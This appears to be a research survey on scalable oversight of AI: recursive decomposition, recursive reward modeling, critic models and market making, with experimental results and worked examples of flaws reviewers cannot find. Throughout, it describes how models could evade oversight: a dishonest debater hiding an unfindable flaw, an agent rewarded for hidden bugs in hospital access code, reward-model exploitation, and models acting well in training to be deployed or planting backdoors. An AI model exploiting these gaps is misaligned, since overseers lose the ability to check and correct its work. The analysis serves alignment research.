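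Ought reviewed these 21 errors by hand. Many were ordinary leaf errors, since some steps were too complex for the judges. For example, one expert argued that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The judges overlooked that no subclaim showed the reviewer was excited about the politics.

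Other errors came from lost context. One review called the activists in a film "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and an expert quoted this to support the false claim that they were in high school. The rest of the review made clear that they weren't, but the relevant remarks were scattered, and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of quotation. True claims could also be hard to support with short quotations, because two paragraphs of description can make it obvious that a reviewer likes a film even though no single sentence does.

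Ought's list of causes doesn't include subquestions that nobody could answer. Anyone who read the whole review, perhaps 5,000 characters, could work out what was wrong with a bad tree. In the China example, the second expert's only difficulty was that they couldn't use a quotation to say "there is no evidence for this part".

The experts argued for false claims in half of the trees, but nobody asked them to hide a flaw that no one could find. Ought's rule would have done little to prevent that. In the four-leaf version of the formal-logic construction, each leaf has a 75% chance of being true. Judges who correctly rated every leaf at 75% would have passed them all at the 50% threshold and accepted a false conclusion.

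### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels far too long for the models to read in one go. A fixed algorithm cut the book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary remained. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries for one passage or group of summaries at a time, without having read the book. Without the splitting, each piece of training data would have cost over fifty times as much. The procedure resembles the amplification loop, except that the algorithm chooses the decomposition.

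For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

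Errors in the summaries of individual passages compounded as those summaries were combined. Summaries of full books received significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any individual level. Training on the whole tree of summaries gave no better results than training on one small part of it, typically 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them.

The clearest example of lost context comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. A character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". The people judging the next level up compared the new summary only with the summaries below it, not with the book, and by default they assumed those summaries were correct. They would have had no reason to doubt the proposal, and might well have marked down a summary that left out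 such an important event.

Wu and colleagues, whose study involved no attempt to mislead anyone, also describe a problem that more careful summarising would not fix. Small signs of growing love or resentment may run through a whole novel, each too minor to belong in its chapter's summary. The final summary can then miss a main theme even if every lower summary is good. They suspect that even a learned decomposition might not solve this, and leave open which kinds of task can be decomposed.

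### A million steps without an error

By 2025, language models could carry out much longer decompositions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had failed to write out a whole solution for more than five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

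Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers for a step until one was k votes ahead of every other, with k = 3 in the full run. It threw away overlong and badly formatted answers, which tended to come from calls where the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

If a single call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right answer with probability

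pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance that the whole solution is correct is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For p = 99.9% and the 20-disk puzzle, making one call per step is practically certain to produce at least one error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a fully correct solution to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

Voting therefore dealt with the leaf errors. It worked because the errors were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting. Context was not a problem either, since a player who knows the strategy needs only the position of the disks and the previous move.

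Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and they say they tested execution rather than insight. They report promising results from preliminary experiments in which models also chose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. But they consider the central open question to be whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

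### Long documents and long checklists

Other recent systems let the model decide how to split its work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) place a long document outside the model and let the model write code to examine it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. The model can then handle documents more than ten times longer than it could read at once. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long-document task, the median gain was 26% over a method that condenses the text as it goes and 13% over Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. These figures compare whole systems, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining failures came from the leaves, the missing context or the choice of subquestions.

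*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three causes of failure: task noise, which comes from dependencies between chunks of a document; model noise, which is confusion that grows with input length; and aggregator noise, which comes from mistakes in combining the answers. Splitting helps most when confusion grows faster than linearly with length and few dependencies cross between chunks. A weaker model working on chunks can then beat a stronger one that reads the whole document at once. Task noise is lost context, while the other two are ordinary mistakes in answering or combining. The scheme has no separate category for subquestions that the model can't answer however short the chunk is.

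The most relevant results for supervision are more recent. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) studied models that grade work against long lists of criteria. They split the list among several model calls, each of which saw all the evidence, and measured agreement with expert graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When grading one attempt to replicate a piece of AI research against 116 criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.789 with the list split and 0.604 with a single call. The single call reached 0.598 when given as much computation as the split calls combined.

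The gain was smaller for legal documents, from 0.612 to 0.655 over thirteen tasks. On 187 reports of clinical trials, with 22 questions each, splitting helped only the weakest of three models; the other two could already keep track of 22 questions.

In these experiments, the experts' rubric supplied the decomposition. Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting individual criteria into sub-checks, which is closer to what H does in amplification. This raised agreement by 0.118 for a mid-tier model on a dataset whose criteria divided into parts that a judge could verify, but lowered it for most other combinations of model and dataset. The subquestions may have been harder than the original criterion, but lost context or mistakes in combining the answers could also explain this pattern.

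### What local checks leave out

The strategy and the position of the disks determine whether a move in the Towers of Hanoi is right, and a model that knows both can usually tell. When a model can check every step of a task this way, the task's decomposition is answerable by construction. Success on such a task is good evidence that developers can control leaf errors over enormous numbers of steps. But the task has no subquestions that are beyond the model, so success is almost no evidence about decompositions that have them.

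MAKER's method would not catch the false leaf in the formal-logic construction. A model that relies only on the odds answers "true" for every leaf, so the votes are unanimous, and the answers are short and well formatted. Voting corrects occasional errors on steps the model usually gets right, but makes errors more likely on steps it usually gets wrong. If the model answers a step correctly only 10% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts this to about 0.14%.

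Many tasks also fall between finding a puzzle move and finding a factor of RSA-2048. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether a later system is scheming. A safety assessment might depend on many such judgments, and experts may disagree about each one. Decomposition is still useful if the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole, but it is not known how far this holds for alignment research.

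None of the studies in this section included a participant who tried to build an argument with a flaw that nobody could locate. Ought's experts came closest when they supported false claims. The adversary in Akinwande and colleagues' study could present work more flatteringly but could not change the work itself.

### Could these experiments have detected the problem?

Irving doubted that later experiments could have. The subject came up in June 2025 in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing a debate protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. Barnes was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also acknowledged that the evidence on her own side was weak. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building such arguments for any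 claim doesn't work, and that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have found more stable arguments than they did.

Irving agreed with her. He thought the scalable oversight experiments done since the original paper, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", which left too little empirical work on the details. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments.

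Barnes proposed the stricter standard. She wanted well-trained, well-informed judges to engage deeply with each question, and experimenters to ask whether the method gets the correct answer "with very high reliability". Experimenters who instead look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had been stressing the same point to Jacob Pfau, another commenter, as a difference between Barnes's experiments and some of the later ones.

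Shallow examples are poor tests for obfuscation, because a judge can search a small argument completely. Ought's trees had about four steps each. Its best accuracy, 69%, was better than guessing but well short of the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for in the physics debates. The Towers of Hanoi run meets a far higher standard of reliability than either, but the task had nothing to obfuscate.

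Under Barnes's standard, small, deep experiments can show that a method is bad much more easily than they can show that it is good. If a method gets four of twenty hard questions wrong, it is almost certainly not 99% reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that it is 99% reliable takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and the result applies only to questions like those tested. Training would push a dishonest debater toward other kinds of questions.

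Pfau suggested a dataset to find out how often honest debaters have stable arguments available. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof is in the book. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau was unsure what independent pieces of evidence for that would look like.

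## Recursive reward modeling when no assistant can point to the flaw

Recursive reward modeling splits only the evaluation of a task, whereas in iterated amplification people split the task itself into subquestions. For example, an agent writes an entire novel, or makes an entire change to a program, using whatever methods it has learned. A person then judges the result with help from assistants that each examine part of it. The agent never has to work through subquestions that don't suit it, but the assistants may still be unable to find the flaws in its work.

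### How the scheme works

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from ordinary reward modeling. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, for example by choosing the better of two attempts. A reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. The user only has to recognise good results, so the method can train agents to do things the user can't. It relies on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers, which are as hard to check as to give, but they expect it to hold again if the agent must also explain its answer.

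The recursive version repeats this on harder and harder tasks. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge alone. This agent then helps the user judge the results of a harder task, and the user trains the next agent on those judgments, which can help with a task that is harder still. To help judge a fantasy novel, assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing the novel, and the user trains these assistants by reward modeling too. As the chain grows, the assistants do a larger share of the evaluation.

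The user has to split the evaluation so that the assistants together cover every aspect of the novel. If no assistant checks some aspect, training may change it in any way, including for the worse. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation while another points out what the proposal omits. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes cause larger ones in the next agent. They think that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by induction, from each agent to the next, that every agent in the chain is aligned.

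### One plan and its worst weakness

Leike has also described the scheme in a simplified form with two agents. Agent A₁ proposes a plan x. Assistant A₂ names the worst weakness y in the plan. The human checks whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or rejects the plan. Let φ(x, y) be true if the plan passes. A₁ wants φ(x, y) to be true and A₂ wants it to be false, so A₁ aims at

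∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is a plan x such that φ(x, y) holds for every weakness y". Each further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for every". Mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of these, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy has the same gap as the early theorems about debate, because it assumes that A₂ plays perfectly. A real A₂ reports the worst weakness it can find with the computation it has. If we call that weakness A₂(x), the human only checks

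φ(x, A₂(x))

This can be true even though φ(x, y) is false for some other weakness y that A₂ had no realistic chance of finding.

Unlike a debater in a recursive debate, A₂ can show that a result is wrong without saying where the mistake is. If A₁'s program reports that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, A₂ can run a primality test and explain it to the human, who can then reject the program. The difficult cases are those in which A₂ finds neither the flaw nor any separate proof that there is one.

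### A large software change

Suppose A₁ rewrites the part of a hospital's computer system that controls who may see each patient's records. The change covers 1,000 functions (small units of code), too many for the human to read. One assistant reviews each function, another runs the tests, and a third compares the code with the hospital's privacy rules. None of them reports a serious problem.

But two of the functions cause a fault together. One stores a doctor's permissions for ten minutes so that the system doesn't have to look them up each time. The other restarts any interrupted export of records and resets the ten-minute clock whenever it does. Each looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees it alone, but together they could let a doctor who has left the hospital go on copying records for as long as the connection keeps dropping.

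If A₂ named this flaw, the human could confirm it in minutes by running the two functions. Finding it is much harder, because 1,000 functions form 499,500 pairs. If A₂ can examine 5,000 pairs and chooses them at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A flaw that needed three functions would be hidden among more than 166 million combinations. A₂ would instead start with functions that share data, and would often find the flaw that way. The flaw is obfuscated only if such clues don't help.

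When A₂ finds nothing, the human has no reason to reject the change, so the default is to accept it. The reward model learns that changes like this one are good, and it rewards A₁ for the fault along with the rest of the change.

This matters even if A₁ isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose it writes 100 changes, of which 60 are sound, 30 have ordinary flaws that A₂ finds nine times out of ten, and 10 have hidden flaws that A₂ finds once in a hundred times. On average, the human approves all 60 sound changes, 3 with ordinary flaws and 9.9 with hidden ones. The review cuts the share of flawed changes from 40% to about 18%, so A₂ is useful. But more than three quarters of the flawed changes that are still rewarded have hidden flaws. Training on these rewards therefore discourages ordinary flaws but does almost nothing about hidden ones. If a change with a hidden flaw is easier to write than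 a sound one, training may make such changes more common.

Leike and colleagues describe an example of this kind of drift in Atari games. After the reward model stopped receiving fresh feedback, the agent trained against it got higher and higher scores from it while the real game score plummeted. They recommend continuing to collect feedback during training so that users can correct such loopholes. This works for loopholes that the user notices, with or without help.

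Rejecting a change whenever A₂ reports a suspected flaw it can't point to would reduce completeness, as in debate. If A₂ earns a reward for each rejection, it will learn to report a suspected flaw in every change.

Training A₂ runs into the same difficulty. When A₂ names a flaw, the human can check it and reward A₂ accordingly. When A₂ reports nothing, the human has to know whether the change has a flaw to reward that report correctly, which is what A₂ was meant to help with. Adding an assistant A₃ to review A₂'s reports helps much more with invented flaws than with overlooked ones. A₃ can easily expose an invented flaw because the report gives its supposed location, but it has to find an overlooked flaw without any such help.

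### What critics have found in summaries and code

Experiments on this scheme have mostly studied critics, models that point out flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise what a text says on a given topic and to criticise such summaries. People given eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working without them, and about the same share of their criticisms were valid.

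For some summaries, the writer had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw and recorded what it was. Readers found these flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. Even with help, they missed more than half of the flaws in summaries no longer than a paragraph. These flaws weren't obfuscated in the strict sense, since the writers knew where they were.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who took a median of about fifty minutes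 per example. On code where ChatGPT had made the errors itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem.

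Critics also invent problems. McAleese and colleagues found that versions of the critic that made up more bugs tended to catch more real ones, and they don't know what balance between the two would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a format in which the critic may agree with the proposed answer, which removes one reason to invent a flaw. The judge then has to decide how much weight to give the critic's agreement, which is the same problem as with the silent A₂.

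McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code. They did not investigate complex bugs spread over many lines, which they say may be hard to locate or explain. The fault in the hospital's system is a bug of this type. McAleese and colleagues also describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and say they don't know whether it can support further steps.

### Detecting a flaw without being able to explain it

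Saunders and colleagues came closest to measuring obfuscation when they compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it explains them.

The test compared two ways of choosing between two answers that a model had written to the same question. The first method took the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the answer with the less serious criticisms was chosen. If the first method tends to pick better answers, the model is detecting problems that its critiques don't convey.

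The models' ratings were a better guide than their critiques for topic summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that a set of short conditions all hold. The ratings did better on 3-SAT even though a critique only has to name one condition that fails, which anyone can check at a glance. The critiques were the better guide for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. The gap for summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, and the other tasks showed no consistent trend.

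These results are hard to interpret. A model may rate a summary as poor because it recognises a careless writer's style, which produces a gap even though the model hasn't detected any particular flaw. A model that is unaware of the hospital fault will neither give the code a low rating nor criticise it, so the worst case for supervision adds nothing to the gap. Saunders and colleagues say that their approach has no answer for problems that a model can't put into words, and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

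### Critics of critics

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used two levels of evaluation for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A verifier lists the errors in a proof and gives it a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. In training, the verifier earned reward for matching experts' grades on a sample of proofs, so it could earn full reward for a correct grade while listing errors that didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on expert ratings of the verifier's reports. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the grade, and its score became part of the verifier's reward.

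The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier graded proofs no more accurately than before. The meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, so they show a real improvement only to the extent that it agrees with experts. One would expect accuracy to stay the same if the second level mainly removes invented errors.

Shao and colleagues then used the two levels to grade new proofs automatically. The verifier reads each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviews every report of an error. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof receives that grade. If no reading produces a confirmed error, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with those of experts.

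The default rule here is to accept an answer if a long search finds no flaw. How reliable that is depends on how easy the flaw is to find. In their most demanding tests, Shao and colleagues had the model check a proof 64 times. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,024, all 64 miss it about 94% of the time. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, but checks by one model probably miss some of the same flaws.

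The rule seems to work for competition mathematics. Experts who assessed the final proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For the problems it didn't solve, it usually identified the real errors in its attempts. But a thorough search is feasible in this field because an expert can check a competition proof line by line.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluation keeps getting easier with each added level of critique. Its 32 participants worked on multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese examinations. Some answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. The next group also read two critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers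 to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. A majority vote among seven direct answers, which takes about as much effort as the third level, reached only 86%.

Accuracy no longer rose with every level of critique when people evaluated answers and critiques by AI models on harder questions. With the larger of two Qwen models, accuracy in mathematics was 69% at the first level of critique, 70% at the second and 66% at the third. With the smaller model, accuracy on English questions was 59%, 67% and 64%. The drops at the third level amount to two or three questions out of 64 and may be chance. Wen and colleagues also report that current models have notable limitations in criticising critiques.

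### Which results rely on known answers

The scheme is meant for tasks where nobody knows the right answer, but most of these experiments needed one somewhere.

| Study | What the researchers already knew | Results obtained without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted flaws in the misleading summaries, and exact solutions to the puzzles | About 50% more criticisms of ordinary summaries, as judged by the people who wrote them |
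| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs that contractors had inserted or already detected | Problems confirmed in 24% of the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged |
| Shao and colleagues | Expert grades for proofs and for the verifier's reports | Automatic grades in the last two rounds of training |
| Wen and colleagues | The answer key for each examination | None |

Known answers matter most when researchers train the critic. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on code without inserted bugs did far worse. They suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare the critiques with. A human training A₂ to review the hospital's code would have the same problem, and it would be worse because the code is much longer.

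Two papers from 2026 still rely on outside knowledge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses a weak model to criticise a stronger model's answers. It keeps a critique for training only if the critique is relevant and the stronger model answers correctly after reading it. This filters out misleading advice, but only on questions where someone can recognise the correct answer. *EnGRICH* extracts general criteria from critiques written by people. A meta-critic then uses these criteria to reward good critiques on other data where only the final verdict is known. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven benchmarks. This method applies what people wrote to more data, but the meta-critic may also miss a flaw that no human critic would have thought to look for.

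### Leike's reply

Jan Leike answers the objection in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a later essay about the approach he was pursuing at OpenAI. He restates the problem as some tasks being much harder to evaluate than to do. He agrees that recursive reward modeling won't work well on such tasks, so the question for him is how many important tasks are like this.

His example is a program that depends on some number N being prime. If A₁ used a primality test, the assistant can explain the test and the human can accept it as evidence. If A₁ relied on an "intuition" that it can't support, the assistant can point out the missing evidence, and under Leike's default rule the human rejects the program, whether the intuition is right or A₁ is trying to sneak in a bug.

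The drawback is that people lose good work. They may have to use slower code or do the task themselves, even though the model could have done it well. Leike thinks this loss could be acceptable in automated alignment research, because a system that does this research doesn't have to compete with less careful systems in a market. He has said that there was never good reason to expect amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling to scale without limit. He thinks recursive reward modeling won't, and that it only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. He has also said that he doesn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to this for a while.

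Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "quantitative limitation", so they and Leike agree that there is a limit but disagree about what lies beyond it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. To supervise a model that makes such decisions, people would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or a method like imitative generalisation.

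### Testing both positions

Leike's rule works well for a bare claim, because the assistant can see that the evidence is missing. The hospital's software change comes with plenty of evidence, since every function passed its review and every test succeeded. A₂ can't point to anything missing except an examination of half a million pairs, and it could say the same about any sound change of that size. A human who rejected changes on this ground would reject nearly all large ones. How much sound work Leike's rule would block therefore depends on how often important work looks like the hospital's code, which nobody has measured.

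Leike also argues that if models often detected flaws they couldn't explain, researchers should be able to measure the gap between detecting and explaining. The gap in the summary experiments was surprisingly small, and his team struggled to produce a clear example of one even with a code dataset made for the purpose. He finds it worrying, though, that the gap doesn't shrink in larger models. The small gap is some evidence that the problem was rare in the models and tasks of the time. It is weak evidence about large tasks, because people needed at most about ten minutes for each summary and because the gap doesn't include flaws that a model fails to detect.

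His evidence that research is easy to evaluate comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5%, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since both committees can overlook the same error.

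Leike acknowledges that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, he adds, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues describe a different obstacle, in which the assistants' questions are no easier than the original one. Judging a plan to deal with climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may require predicting the climate.

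Barnes and Christiano's claim about important decisions also has little direct support. It rests largely on their physics debates, in which people deliberately built the misleading arguments. In recursive reward modeling, A₁ only has to produce work that passes review, and we don't know whether training would push it toward flaws of this kind.

For summaries, short programs and competition proofs, the evidence favours Leike. Critics find many flaws that people miss, and their help is useful even when it is far from complete. For large programs and for research that depends on many uncertain judgments, neither side has a relevant experiment. A useful experiment would be to take programs of increasing size, plant faults that arise only when several functions interact, and measure how often a critic finds them with a fixed amount of computation. Researchers could then train A₁ against that critic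 and see whether the remaining faults become harder to find.

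## Market making, which predicts what a judge will finally believe

In recursive reward modeling, an assistant either points out a flaw or stays silent, and the human has to decide what the silence means. Market making instead gives the human a probability that a judge will accept the answer after hearing the arguments about it. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed the scheme and described it as related to debate.

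### The procedure and its two losses

The scheme uses two models, M and Adv, and a human judge, H. For a yes-or-no question Q, training runs as follows:

1. M predicts the probability p₀ that H will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. Adv writes an argument x₀ that it expects to change M's prediction as much as possible.
3. M reads the question together with x₀ and makes a new prediction, p₁.
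4. Adv adds another argument, M predicts again, and this continues until M's predictions stop changing.
5. H reads the question and all of Adv's arguments, and gives a final probability p*.

After training, developers keep M and discard Adv. M can then answer a new question without seeing any arguments, because its first prediction should already match what H would end up believing. Hubinger doubts that Adv would be of much use by then, because its arguments stop changing M's predictions as M learns to expect them.

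Each of M's predictions has a loss, a score that training tries to lower:

L_M,ₜ = −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

The loss is lowest when pₜ equals p*. If H ends up 90% convinced, M's loss is 0.33 for a prediction of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.08 for 10%. Adv's loss at the same step is

L_Adv,ₜ = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

so Adv does best by moving M's next prediction as far as it can in either direction. The true answer to Q appears in neither formula.

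For open-ended questions, M assigns a probability to every answer that H might write. M's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to H's actual answer. Adv's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between M's new and old predictions, which measures how poorly the old one approximates the new one.

### The prediction-market analogy

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price of a share is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and one trader can raise the event's probability to 80%. This trader can buy 20 shares for $10 and then act, which makes the shares worth $16 on average. A trader who can make the event less likely can profit by betting against it, and larger changes in probability bring larger profits. Hubinger reasons that if the price stays the same even though traders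 could act like this, it must already reflect everything they could do.

In market making, M predicts the probability that H will finally answer yes, much as a market maker in finance sets a price. Adv acts as the trader and uses arguments to change that probability. A prediction that no argument can change estimates H's "reflective equilibrium", the opinion H would hold after hearing every argument for and against. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over debate, where the judge hears only the best arguments for two answers.

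### Why both models must ignore later steps

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each minimises its loss at the current step and ignores later steps. Suppose M's prediction is 50%, and Adv can give either a misleading fact that would raise it to 70% or a full explanation that would lower it to 20%. A myopic Adv gives the explanation immediately because it moves the prediction by 30 points, while the misleading fact moves it by only 20. If M doesn't predict the explanation, an Adv that plans ahead can gain 70 points in total by giving the misleading fact first (20 points) and then the explanation (50 points).

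An older proposal by Katja Grace has a similar weakness. She suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind, but Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work because the liar would earn the most by releasing information in tiny pieces.

M needs to be myopic because its outputs can affect what it is trying to predict. A model that planned ahead might steer H towards opinions that are easy to predict, or behave well during training only to get deployed. Hubinger therefore adds a term to both losses. To compute it, H estimates, with M's help, the probability that the model is not myopic.

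Hubinger expects this to be easier to check than the corresponding property in debate. Debaters have to plan several steps ahead within a debate, so an overseer must work out whether their planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign. He describes this as the main point of the proposal.

### A false argument that nobody can refute

Suppose the question is whether the design of a dam is safe, and in fact it isn't. M has learned that similar designs often fail, so it starts at 30%. Adv then presents a calculation with 1,024 steps which concludes that the dam is safe. One step is wrong, but neither the models nor H can find it. With invented figures, the run might go like this:

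| Step | M's prediction | M's loss | What Adv adds | Adv's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 1.07 | The long calculation | 0.55 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.44 | "Similar dams have failed, so there must be a mistake somewhere" | 0.05 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.44 | Fifty steps of the calculation, chosen at random and all correct | 0.04 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.44 | Nothing that changes the prediction | 0 |

H reads everything and answers 84%. M's loss is highest for its first prediction, which was the only one on the correct side of 50%. Over many runs like this, M learns to predict about 84% from the start, which is an accurate forecast of H's opinion even though the dam is unsafe.

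If Adv could find the wrong step, pointing it out might lower the prediction from 85% to 10%, which would earn Adv 0.75, more than it got for the false calculation. Adv therefore has a reason to refute its own false arguments whenever it can, and M learns that such arguments won't convince H in the end. No participant in amplification has the job of refuting false arguments. But as with the opponent in a debate, the incentive is useless if finding the flaw takes more computation than Adv has.

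Hubinger also adapts cross-examination to the scheme, so that a later Adv can question the saved copy that wrote an argument, or inspect it with interpretability tools. If the copy knew that a statement was false, Adv earns a large reward for exposing the lie. In the dam example, the copy never found the error, so it can't reveal where the error is. It might reveal that it doubted the conclusion or guessed some steps, which would give H a reason to distrust the whole calculation. This would help only if the copy answered honestly or the tools could read its doubts reliably.

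In market making, the default rule for a long argument that nobody has refuted is whatever H tends to believe about it. If H usually trusts such arguments, M will give a high probability for the unsafe dam. If H has learned to distrust them, M will stay near 30%, but it will do the same for a safe dam whose only support is an equally long, correct calculation. The trade-off between soundness and completeness therefore depends on H's judgment, which developers can influence only by choosing and instructing H.

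A settled price can also be wrong for a simpler reason. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that Adv's first argument might persuade H to give an extreme answer and stop reading, so no later argument could change that answer. Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem.

Another commenter asked what would happen with questions that take H much longer to think through than any in training. The example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M predicts what H thinks at that point, which may be close to arbitrary. Hubinger said he intended training to stop only when the predictions settle, but he couldn't really say what M would do with questions that take longer to settle than any in training.

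He conceded a more basic point in the same exchange. Even if M always reported H's final belief, H might find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every possible counterargument. He thought this final belief would probably still be better than the outcome of a debate, because it isn't limited to two sides, but he did not "believe that very strongly".

### What H can learn from a list of arguments

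Rohin Shah, of the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that market making can handle far fewer questions than debate. A judge in a debate only has to decide which side argued better, and the transcript can follow one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In market making, H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments and has no reason to trust Adv's claims.

Shah gave the example of adding up a list of numbers when each argument may state only the sum of two numbers. For 1,024 numbers, a debate takes about ten rounds of halving, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, H can't check a claim about half the list, so Adv has to go through all 1,023 additions. Shah compared market making to NP and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

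In this version H reads every argument, so a flaw can't sit in a branch that nobody opened. Obfuscation is still possible, because H can read the whole four-leaf argument for F, which fits on a few lines, and still be unable to settle A, B or C.

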